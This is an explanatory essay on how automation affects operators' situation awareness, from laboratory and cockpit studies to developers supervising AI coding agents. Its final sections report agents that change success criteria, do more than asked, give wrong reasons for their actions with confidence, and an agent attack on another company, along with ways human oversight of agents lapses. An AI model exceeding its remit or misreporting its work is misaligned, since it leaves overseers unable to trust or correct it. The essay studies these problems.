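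Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause, after ruling out other explanations. If participants had stopped paying attention, trusted the system too much to look, or lost information from the display, their level 1 answers should have been worse, but they weren't.

The inference is reasonable, but the design can't fully separate the mechanisms. A complacent person might read and remember every value without thinking about it, because the system is usually right. She would then do well on level 1 questions and poorly on level 2 questions, which is also what passive processing predicts. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary trust and involvement independently. For example, they could use systems of different reliability and have some participants explain each of the system's choices while others only approve them. A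 short laboratory task also gives lapses in vigilance and complacency less time to develop than a night shift does, so their absence here is weak evidence about their importance in a control room.

Step 3 of the argument also has a gap, because the level of control could have caused both the low awareness and the slow decisions. A participant who has been approving someone else's choices needs time to switch to making her own, even if she understands the situation perfectly. The slower decisions are therefore consistent with the claim that poor awareness delays recovery, but they don't prove it.

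*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides some evidence that making decisions keeps people engaged. Pilots in the study always did the tracking and monitoring by hand, and only the level of automation in a targeting task changed. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and fired. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation, although they had more to do. This is the opposite of what should happen if attention were simply a fixed amount that automation frees for other tasks. But the researchers measured response times, not what the pilots understood, so the result can't show which level of awareness benefited.

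Automation can still improve performance over manual control. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its centre, under ten different levels of automation. The most boxes reached the deadline when the students did everything by hand. The students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy alone and the computer carried out the actions, and fewer when the computer also helped with the strategy. These results are for normal operation, when most of the benefits of automation appear. Automation's effect on awareness is less consistent, and later experiments have given conflicting results on whether more automation always lowers it.

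### Skill loss and automation bias

An operator can understand a situation and still fail to rescue the machine because her manual skills have decayed. Kaber and Endsley list this decay separately from the loss of awareness, and the two usually have different timescales. A ship's operator can lose track of the visibility during a ten-minute phone call and catch up by looking at a graph. But if she hasn't steered by hand for two years, she may turn too late or too hard even when she knows exactly where the ship and the ferry are and what will happen if nobody acts.

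The two problems interact. An operator who is out of practice has to concentrate on steering, which leaves her less attention for the fog and the traffic. She may therefore understand the situation when she takes over but lose track of it afterward. An investigator who looks only at the end of the episode would struggle to tell which problem came first.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice. Suppose the ship's computer recommends a turn to port, where the operator has seen that a ferry is about to cross. She thinks the turn looks dangerous but approves it because she assumes the computer has better data. Her perception, comprehension and projection were all correct, so more awareness wouldn't have prevented the error, though an explanation of the advice might have. Another operator may approve the same turn because complacency had already lowered his awareness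 and he never looked for the ferry. Asking both operators about the ferry just before they approve the turn would distinguish the two cases.

Researchers often extend the term automation bias to cases where a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm, which blurs the distinction. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. The warning that should have alerted them didn't sound because it had no electrical power. The aircraft crashed and only one person on board survived. Kaber and Endsley say the crew relied on the warning system. They may have, but they also skipped the checklist that would have caught the error, and people skip checklists for many reasons. Whatever the reason, the crew didn't know the position of their flaps, so this was a failure of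 awareness.

### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley combined these problems into what she calls the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its operators become less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. An earlier news report on her work, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), attributes this to complacency, excessive trust and boredom, which all get worse as the automation gets better.

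The conundrum claims that operators tend to lose awareness as the machine does more, mainly because they process information passively, and as it becomes more reliable, mainly because they grow complacent. Either claim could be true without the other, because the amount of automation and its reliability can vary separately. A spelling checker can be very reliable and do very little, while an experimental robot may do a whole task unreliably. Endsley's paper reviews several decades of research and doesn't report a new experiment that varies both. Because the conundrum describes a tendency, a single well-prepared operator of a reliable machine wouldn't refute it.

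Even if the conundrum is true, it doesn't follow that better machines are more dangerous. That depends on how fast readiness falls compared with how fast failures become rarer. Take three invented versions of the ship's navigation system, and assume that every failure is equally serious:

| Version | It fails once every | The operator rescues | A failure goes unrescued once every |
|---|---|---|---|
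| First | 100 hours | 90% of failures | 1,000 hours |
| Second | 200 hours | 70% of failures | about 670 hours |
| Third | 10,000 hours | 20% of failures | 12,500 hours |

The second version fails half as often as the first, but the ship is less safe because the operator misses three times as large a share of the failures. With the third version, she catches almost none of the failures, yet the ship is safer than with either earlier version. In general, making the system more reliable reduces safety only if the share of failures she misses grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. She missed 10% of the first version's failures, and that share can't rise above 100%, so any system that fails less than a tenth as often as the first version will be safer even if she catches none of its failures.

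So the conundrum is most worrying when a machine is reliable enough that its operator becomes less vigilant, but still can't run safely without her. It is no longer a concern once the machine can run without an operator. Passengers in an automatic lift don't know how to operate it by hand, and nobody thinks they should train to do so in case it fails.

In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, a set of slides for a talk, Endsley (2018) argued that self-driving cars would have to outperform human drivers before they could be safer on their own, and that drivers must stay alert until then. She reported that Waymo's test cars averaged 5,596 miles in 2017 between disengagements, when the automated driving was switched off or a person took over. Human drivers averaged about 490,000 miles between crashes. The comparison is rough because many disengagements would not have ended in a crash. Waymo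 has since run taxis with nobody at the wheel, so there is no driver who might be unready to take over, but remote staff still advise the cars when they get stuck.

Her threshold should be adjusted to account for whether the supervisor, at their actual level of readiness, prevents more harm than they cause. A machine that drives slightly worse than a person may still be safer alone if its supervisor intervenes wrongly. A supervisor who catches some of the machine's mistakes may improve safety even when it drives slightly better than a person.

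It is also hard to know that a machine has reached the safe end. To be 95% confident that the third navigation system fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, its makers would need about 30,000 hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous running for one ship. A fleet could collect those hours faster, but they would count only for the conditions in which the ships sailed, so hours mostly in clear weather would be weak evidence of the system's reliability in fog. The failures that remain may also be the hardest or most harmful ones, which would break the assumption behind the table.

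## Whether more automation always means less awareness

Endsley's conundrum concerns both how much a machine does and how reliably it does it. Much of the argument about how much it does has centred on what the psychologist Christopher Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. His slides for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), compare working automation to a standing tree, which helps as long as it stays up.

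The lumberjack effect is a set of four predictions about what happens as the degree of automation (DOA) rises: routine performance improves, workload falls, operators lose situation awareness, and they perform worse when the automation fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. Surgeons with a more automated version should work faster and more accurately while it runs properly, but have more trouble if it fails.

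Wickens and colleagues think operators perform poorly after automation fails because they have lost awareness. If awareness doesn't fall, the poor performance must have some other cause, such as rusty skills.

### Eighteen experiments

In 2014, Wickens's group published the main evidence for the lumberjack effect, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The group ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom, and then ranked them again by results such as awareness. Two conditions received different ranks for a result only if they differed by a statistically significant amount, and otherwise they tied.

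The group then used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. To calculate it, you take every pair of conditions and check whether the more automated one also ranks higher on the result. Tau is 1 if it does in every pair, −1 if it ranks lower in every pair, and 0 if the two cancel out. Suppose researchers compare three navigation systems for our cargo ships. Operators are significantly less aware with the most automated system, but the other two systems don't differ. Two of the three pairs then go against automation and the third is a tie. With the usual correction for ties,

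tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82,

where 3 is the number of pairs and 2 is the number of pairs that are not tied on awareness.

The group averaged the taus from all the experiments that had measured each outcome:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
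| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

The last column gives the probability of a result at least this strong, in the predicted direction, if automation made no difference.

All four averages have the predicted sign, and the evidence for better routine performance is strong. The workload result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the published p-value doesn't match its test statistic, which gives a p-value of about 0.11.

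Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change significantly in four and rose in two. The awareness result only just reaches the usual 5% threshold in a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.10. The one-tailed value also depends heavily on single experiments, rising to about 0.10 without the most negative one, which was unpublished at the time, and dropping to about 0.02 without the most positive one.

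The average tau also doesn't show how much awareness operators lost. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 for any statistically significant drop, however small, but 0 for a large drop if the sample was too small to confirm it. So the −0.29 for awareness can't be compared with an ordinary correlation, such as the 0.29 that Bakdash and colleagues found between awareness and performance.

The experiments in the group also differed in what they measured as awareness. Some used SAGAT or self-ratings, and others counted errors, such as following the machine's bad advice. Some of the apparent loss of awareness may therefore be automation bias, as with the operator who saw the ferry but approved the turn anyway.

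### From analysing to choosing

Wickens's group also looked for conditions that made the lumberjack effect stronger. They found a large difference in six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. A ship's computer moves from the first kind to the second when it proposes a course as well as classifying collision risks. The average tau in these experiments was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure.

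Their explanation is that operators who choose an action themselves are better prepared to take over, which is close to Endsley and Kiris's proposal about passive processing.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and members of the same group ran both. The group had also checked whether training, the number of tasks or the design of the display made a difference and found that none of them did, and testing several explanations raises the chance that one will fit by luck. Only three of the six experiments measured awareness, and two of those found no effect. The proposed step from analysis to choice is therefore a plausible account of why people recover badly, but there is hardly any direct evidence that awareness drops at that step.

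Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which awareness was higher and workload lower when a computer selected among the options, even though automating that choice would be expected to reduce awareness. Performance improved only slightly. After a failure, participants recovered worse if the computer had been carrying out the actions. Automation can therefore affect awareness and readiness to take over differently, depending on which stage is automated.

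Endsley and Kaber's experiment is also hard to fit into a single ranking. The meta-analysis gives it a workload tau of +0.80, meaning workload rose with the degree of automation, but Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer made the selection. Ranking all the conditions from least to most automated can hide a benefit that appears at one stage.

### What drivers do with spare attention

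Automation may free an operator's attention for understanding the situation or for something else. Driving is a good setting for studying this because researchers can see whether a driver is watching the road or a film.

de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, reviewed studies of two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control manages a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, while the driver steers. Highly automated driving, as they defined it, covered any system that also steers.

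Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at an average of 43.5% of the maximum when driving by hand, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control and 22.7% with highly automated driving. In 12 studies where drivers were given tasks on a screen in the car, those with cruise control completed 12% more tasks than manual drivers, and those in highly automated cars completed more than two and a half times as many as manual drivers. The larger change came when drivers no longer had to steer, since a driver who is steering can't look away for long.

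The effect of automation on awareness depended on what drivers did with the attention it freed. In a real military convoy, 12 drivers looked for objects such as barrels and traffic cones along the route. They found 47% of them when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove. In a simulator study, drivers who had to do visual tasks such as reading a map noticed 63% of the sheep and police cars at the roadside in the automated car and 77% when driving by hand.

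The drivers in both studies were following instructions, but drivers who are free to choose often watch a film. In another simulator study, drivers used a DVD player for about a third of the time in a highly automated car, compared with less than 3% when driving by hand. All of them drove by hand first, so some of the difference may come from boredom or getting used to the simulator. On a test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car even though the researchers had told them that the steering might fail.

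De Winter and colleagues also treated slow responses to emergencies as evidence of poor awareness. In one study, when the car in front braked hard, drivers pressed the brake 1.60 seconds after first glancing at the danger if they had been using automation, and 0.85 seconds after if they had been driving manually. The longer delay could reflect slower understanding, but a driver whose foot is on the floor also needs more time to reach the brake.

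The convoy result also needs caution because spotting barrels tests perception, the first level of awareness. Drivers who find more barrels don't necessarily understand the traffic better or predict it more accurately. The review still shows that automation doesn't have to reduce awareness, at least at this level, if people use it as a chance to look around.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) covers a narrower group of systems, which steer and control speed but require the driver to supervise at all times. It analyses 41 studies with 1,482 participants and expresses the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. It does not pool any measure of awareness, but its results test whether automation frees attention.

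Overall, the difference in workload between manual and partly automated driving was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. De Winter and colleagues' workload percentages came only from drivers' ratings and included some systems that needed less supervision. Vasta and Biondi combined ratings with other measures, such as heart rate, brain activity and reaction times. In the ratings alone, drivers found automation clearly easier only when they also had another task to do. Supervising a car may take about as much effort as driving it, while making it easier to do something else as well.

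Drivers nevertheless looked away from the road and other areas relevant to driving more often (a medium-sized difference of 0.51). Some of those extra glances went to the instrument panel, where drivers might have been checking the automation, but they also looked elsewhere more. They did slightly more side tasks (a difference of 0.28), but this came mainly from three simulator samples, and the difference on real roads was small and not significant. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias (studies with no effect may have gone unpublished) in the results for workload and side tasks, but not for where drivers looked.

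With automation, drivers look away from the road more even when workload measures don't show that they have attention to spare, so the idea that automation frees a fixed amount of attention is too simple. They may look away because the car stays in its lane when they do, whereas a manual driver who stares at her phone soon drifts out of hers.

### The nuclear control room

Most of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the four that didn't. One used air traffic controllers, one airline pilots, and two military personnel, some of whom were working outside their own field. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found a significant effect of automation.

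Jamieson and Skraaning argued that there was little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. They accepted that knowing about the effect might help designers of simple systems, but thought that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from a task students can learn in a few hours may not carry over. The three null results can't establish this by themselves. One study had only six participants and another had three at each level of automation, so both could easily have missed a real effect.

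Jamieson and Skraaning (2020, first published online in 2019) then reported an experiment of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out test procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, either manually or with a computerised system set to one of three degrees of automation. During the procedures, a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close.

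The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the effect was large by conventional standards. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the valve. They concluded that the lumberjack model had "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The first was that the failed valve belonged to the plant, while the system that helped the crews with their procedures kept working throughout. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, for example if the system had recommended a wrong step. A system that helps people manage faults should help them when one occurs, and a more automated system might help more.

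This is a good reason to discount the finding about how crews handled the failure. It has less bearing on awareness, because the lumberjack effect predicts that operators lose track of the process while their automation is still working.

Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had asked operators to rate how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. SAGAT would have tested whether operators knew the position. They also thought that the ratings partly measured general knowledge of the plant. That can't easily explain the result, because the same crews, with the same general knowledge, worked at every degree of automation. But the more automated versions may have directed the crews' attention to the important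 readings, which would have raised their scores even if they knew no more about what was happening.

Operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's study rated themselves as more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, which went against the main finding. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because they had found no matching effect on performance. The ratings deserved more attention because the performance measure had its own problems, although research on SART suggests that self-ratings are often a poor guide to what people know.

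Wickens and colleagues also doubted that the experiment, with only eight crews, was large enough. A simple comparison of two conditions with that many crews has less than a one in four chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so the lack of a detected effect on performance is weak evidence that there was none. The small sample doesn't explain away the rise in awareness, though, because the experiment was large enough to detect it.

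Finally, the lumberjack effect is a trade-off between gains in routine operation and losses after a failure, but Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance. Wickens and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew whether the effect holds in complex workplaces.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. Endsley, who joined the dispute in 2024, considered the stuck valve a realistic failure but largely agreed with the other four objections. She added that a valve had stuck in every scenario, so the crews were probably expecting it after the first one. The crews had also rated the readings at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong.

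Skraaning and Jamieson replied that nobody has adequately validated any measure of awareness for process control. If that is right, it weakens both the objection to their measure and their own claim that awareness rose.

Endsley also defended the lumberjack effect as a statement about probabilities. A few experiments without the effect wouldn't refute it, any more than a few healthy smokers would show that smoking is safe. That is fair, but the claim that automation usually lowers awareness still needs evidence of how often it does. Endsley pointed to the many accidents in which experienced operators had lost track of what their automation was doing. Those accidents show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they can't show that it becomes more common as automation increases, because they don't include the flights and shifts on which nothing went wrong.

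### What both sides could accept

Endsley noted that the nuclear crews had no competing tasks. More automation might therefore have freed them to study the plant, much as it freed the convoy drivers to look for barrels. If so, automation could raise awareness in the control room and still lower it among drivers who are watching a film.

The explanation is incomplete. In the meta-analysis, five experiments found a loss of awareness, and two of those gave participants only one task. Wickens's group also found that the number of tasks made no difference. People can neglect a process even when they have nothing else to do. Whether they have a reason to keep following it may matter more, but researchers have seldom varied this deliberately.

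Both sides could probably accept that automation usually improves routine performance, and that people in fairly simple experiments often do worse after it fails. Neither side has shown what happens to the awareness of professionals in complex work. They also agree that experiments should use more realistic failures. In most experiments the machine fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. An operator who has supervised the same ships for years learns when they are likely to fail, and can watch them more closely when fog is forecast.

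A better test would use many more professional crews and ask them about the current state of the plant while they worked. It would measure their routine performance, give some crews competing tasks, and occasionally make the support system give wrong advice. Licensed crews and full-scale simulators are scarce, so researchers would probably have to pool results from several control rooms.

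## Knowing what the machine itself is doing

The dispute over the nuclear control room was partly about whether the fault lay in the plant or in the system that guided the crews. An operator has to keep track of both. The remote operator of our cargo ships may know exactly where a ship is, how thick the fog is and where the ferry is heading, and still be wrong about what the ship's computer will do.

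The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley's office published while she was chief scientist, lists what an operator must be able to judge about an autonomous system. She has to decide how much confidence to place in it, whether it is working properly and getting good data, whether it can handle the present situation, and whether its actions will meet the goal. For a ship, that requires at least five kinds of knowledge:

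| What she needs to know | Example | If she gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its mode | The computer is holding a fixed heading and ignoring the route | She expects a turn that never comes |
| Its assigned task | It is making for the waiting area, not the berth | She asks for tugs too early |
| Its current plan | It will pass behind the ferry | She tells the ferry that it will pass ahead |
| Its confidence | It rates an echo as 60% likely to be a fishing boat | She treats the label as a fact |
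| Its nearness to its operating limits | Visibility is 1.2 miles and the limit is one mile | She turns to another ship just before she has to take control |

She can fail at any of the three levels here too. She may not see that the ship is holding a fixed heading (level 1). She may see it without knowing that the computer ignores the route in this mode (level 2). Or she may know both but forget that the ship is due to turn in two minutes (level 3).

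### Mode errors and Asiana flight 214

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds. With caps lock on, for example, the letter keys type capitals. A mode error is doing what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another, such as typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on. Mode awareness is knowing which mode a machine is in and therefore what it will do.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots in automated cockpits, argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that automation makes mode errors harder to avoid. Caps lock changes only when somebody presses the key, but an airliner's automation can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude, or as a side effect of something a pilot did for another reason. A pilot who misses a change that called for action can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing.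 Researchers call it an automation surprise when the aircraft then does something she didn't expect, or fails to do something she expected.

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three of the 307 people on board. The captain at the controls was still learning to fly the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that helps pilots descend at the right angle was out of service, so they had to judge the descent themselves. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, this is what happened:

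1. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the proper path. The captain selected a mode called "flight level change" to bring it down faster.
2. In that mode, the automation makes for whatever altitude the crew has set. The crew had set 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already lower than that, so it began to climb.
3. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally moves the levers to control speed, into a mode called "hold". In hold it leaves the levers where they are.
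4. The displays showed the new mode, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.
5. The aircraft slowed. At about 500 feet it passed through 137 knots, the correct approach speed, with the engines still at idle.
6. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They didn't try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It struck the sea wall in front of the runway, more than 30 knots below its proper speed.

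The pilots failed at level 1 when they missed the change to "hold", and again when they didn't watch the airspeed. But the captain could have read the display correctly and still failed at level 2, because he thought that the autothrottle would maintain the speed. The autothrottle can start automatically when the aircraft gets too slow, but not in hold. At 500 feet, the airspeed was exactly right, so only someone who knew that nothing was controlling it would have predicted that it would keep falling.

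Besides the mode error, the board blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of the airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It listed fatigue as a contributing factor, along with the complexity of the automation and the inadequate description of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. A government test pilot had already raised concerns about the same autothrottle behaviour during testing of the Boeing 787, so there was evidence before the accident that the design could surprise a competent pilot. That evidence helps answer an objection that critics of "loss of situation awareness" could raise, which is that investigators reconstructed the captain's beliefs after the crash, partly from what he told them.

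*Autonomous Horizons* advises designers to avoid adding modes and to make the current mode obvious. A more prominent warning might have solved the level 1 problem on flight 214, but it would have helped less with a pilot who misunderstood what the mode meant.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

The 777's modes were confusing, but there was a fixed number of them, and an engineer could have explained each one to the captain. A learned system's behaviours can't be listed and explained this way, because they come from examples instead of rules that engineers wrote. Suppose the ship's computer has learned to recognise other vessels from millions of images. When the sun is low, it may mistake small white boats for breaking waves, but no setting on its display corresponds to that behaviour.

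Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest questions that designers should ask about such a system, including whether it always gives the same answer to the same input and whether a small change in the input can produce a large change in the answer. They imagine software that recommends a landing order for aircraft and keeps changing its recommendation as arrival times shift slightly. A controller who can't make sense of the recommendations might start to ignore them, or might accept them anyway. Larwood and colleagues didn't test this hypothetical example on controllers.

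Operating limits also become harder to know. The operator can check our ship's one-mile visibility limit against a reading. But the ship's vision system may also fail in perfect visibility when it meets a kind of vessel that was rare in its training images, and designers can't put that limit in the manual until they discover it. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the operator as the system nears the edge of its limits, but concede that the edge may be hard to detect. They also suggest designing the system to cope with a wider range of conditions than it is likely to meet. Designers can do this for visibility by testing the ship at half a mile and allowing it to sail only when visibility is at least a mile. It is much less clear what the margin would be for unfamiliar vessels. Larwood and colleagues describe how to validate operating limits as an open research question.

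In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a discussion paper on highly automated warships, Frizell and Weir (2024) explain why an operator may not know that a ship has passed the limits of what it can adapt to. Every system has such limits, whether or not anybody knows them in advance. A complex system can also fail while doing exactly what its programmers told it to do, because they made a false assumption or didn't foresee how its parts would interact.

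Suppose our ship's collision-avoidance software assumes that other vessels hold a fairly steady course. The ship meets thirty racing yachts that turn every minute or two. The sensors and computer are working and visibility is ten miles, so every indicator on the operator's panel is green. The ship is now in conditions it cannot handle, but no alarm sounds because nothing has broken. The operator can see the yachts, but to realise that they are a problem, she would have to know about an assumption that the software's designers may never have written down.

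A backup system can hide a failure from the operator for longer. Frizell and Weir point out that if a second automatic system takes over when the first fails, the operator becomes the third line of defence. If the backup is overwhelmed too, she steps in later, with more damage done and less idea how it happened.

Frizell and Weir recommend using automation only where a person stays in control or where nobody will have to take over from it. This is sensible but hard to apply. To put a task in the second group, designers have to know the machine's limits well enough to be sure that it can handle the whole task, or that its failures will be rare enough to accept. Frizell and Weir offer no data on how often designers get this wrong.

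A learned system can also report its confidence, which should help. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), 26 students watched recordings of simulated drone searches in which the drones explained their decisions on screen. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all.

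Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then changed the display to show a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was below a set threshold, and otherwise just a coloured border indicating that the drone was acting on its own. This gives the operator less to read, but it relies on the drone's confidence being low when the drone is wrong. If the software had identified the ball as a person with 95% confidence, the new display would have omitted the explanation when the operator most needed it. She could still have checked the drone's video if she had a reason to.

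### Supervising software agents

A software agent, as developers now use the term, is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carries it out over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to add a password reset feature for customers to a website. The agent reads forty files, changes twelve of them, installs extra software, writes and runs tests, and reports that it has finished.

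*Autonomous Horizons* warned in 2015 that people fall further out of the loop when they line up many tasks for a machine in advance than when the machine involves them at each step. Developers who use a coding agent are even less involved, because they supply only the goal and the agent draws up the list of tasks.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how an agent produces pages of written reasoning, chooses tools, passes instructions to them, revises its plan and sometimes exchanges messages with other agents, all faster than a person can read. It argues that supervising this activity reduces the attention and skill that supervision requires. This position paper applies the findings of Bainbridge and of Endsley and Kiris to agents, and cites early studies of people who use AI tools, but it doesn't measure anyone's situation awareness.

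Many agents stop and ask for permission before they do something risky, such as running a command that could delete files. On the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, this is level 5, where the machine acts if the person approves. But if an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes thirty seconds to check properly, the developer will spend an hour and forty minutes a day on approvals. Developers with this many requests may develop approval fatigue, where they keep approving but stop paying attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider problem oversight saturation and notes that it can continue for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong.

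Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers who use coding agents. They kept 203 of 583 responses, and most of those they discarded had been completed too quickly. Of the remaining developers, 69% agreed that reading code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce, and 64% said they often approved requests for at least one of seven kinds of agent action without looking closely.

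Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The sample is too small to rule out a larger difference. Even a perfect code review could miss an action such as reading a file of passwords, because the action may leave no trace in the code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The developers who gave their agents the most independence also tended to look least closely at what they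 approved.

The developers reported their own habits, and nobody checked those reports against what they did. Usage records suggest that fewer approvals need not mean less supervision. Wu and colleagues cite data from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often turned on automatic approval but also more often interrupted the agent. Some people may be giving up approvals to watch the work as a whole.

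### Taking the plan for the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did all three researchers. The developers put a lot of effort into planning with the agent beforehand and reviewing its work afterwards, but they rarely watched it while it ran. In the survey by Wu and colleagues a year later, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The two samples differ in many ways, and the interviewed developers mostly gave their agents small, short tasks, so they may have had little reason to watch.

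When reviewing the agent's work, several developers treated its plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One checked the plan and said, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves time because a plan is much shorter than the code. In terms of the three levels of situation awareness, the developer first uses the plan as a projection of what the agent will do, and later as a substitute for perceiving what it did.

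The shortcut works only if the agent keeps to the plan. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which analyses discussions among developers, found complaints that agents interpreted plans differently, changed the success criteria or did more than the developer had asked. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, which was the most common reason. About half had stepped in because it changed more than they had requested. Discussions and surveys like these attract complaints, so they can't show how often agents depart from their plans, but they do show that many users have had this problem.

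Agents' written reasoning is no more reliable as a guide to what they are doing. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent gave the wrong reason for its actions about one time in ten, while sounding as confident as usual.

Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed software engineers working on a task with a coding agent. The engineers read carefully during planning, but their engagement fell as the task went on. The amount of text overwhelmed them, and they looked closely again only when an error appeared. Waiting for an error before looking closely is reasonable if errors are visible, but it misses the kind that Frizell and Weir describe, where everything appears to work.

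*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested that case with 36 participants whose agents' work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they were much better at finding the defect on some tasks than on others. A developer's feeling that she has checked enough is therefore weak evidence that she has.

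These studies measured habits, opinions, engagement and the number of defects people found, so the claim that developers lose situation awareness is an inference. It is plausible, but a developer might instead miss a defect because she never understood that part of the program, in which case she would have missed it in her own code too.

Researchers could measure awareness directly by using SAGAT halfway through an agent's task, asking the operator which files the agent had changed, whether it had departed from the plan and what it would do next. The agent's logs would give exact answers to the first question. The last would be harder to score, because an agent restarted from the same point may do something different.

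### Whether anyone needs to watch

Some developers would reply that this kind of work doesn't require moment-to-moment awareness. A ship's operator has to follow events because she can't undo a collision. But a developer can let an agent work on a separate copy of a program, test the result, check a log of everything the agent did, and restore the earlier version if she dislikes what she finds. One developer in the interviews said that if people could guarantee good tests, they could treat the code as a black box and never look at it.

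The argument is strong where its conditions hold. If an agent can affect only a copy, the developer loses some time when it goes wrong, and she may have saved far more by not watching it. *Looks Fine to Me* also rejects constant vigilance, on the grounds that exhaustive review would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. It recommends helping people recognise when the evidence in front of them can't support the conclusion they are about to draw.

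But each of the three safeguards has gaps. Tests detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and the agent may have written the tests itself. The agent's log is useful only if it exists and somebody reads it, and just 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Rollback works only on things the developer controls, such as her own files. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible when an agent takes irreversible actions. For example, a developer can't undo an attack on another company, like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026.

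Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help but doubt that they are enough, because people seldom read explanations in detail and no display can relieve the tiredness that comes from a long session of approvals. This argument supports changing how people work as well as what they see, but it doesn't show that people have to follow every step the machine takes.

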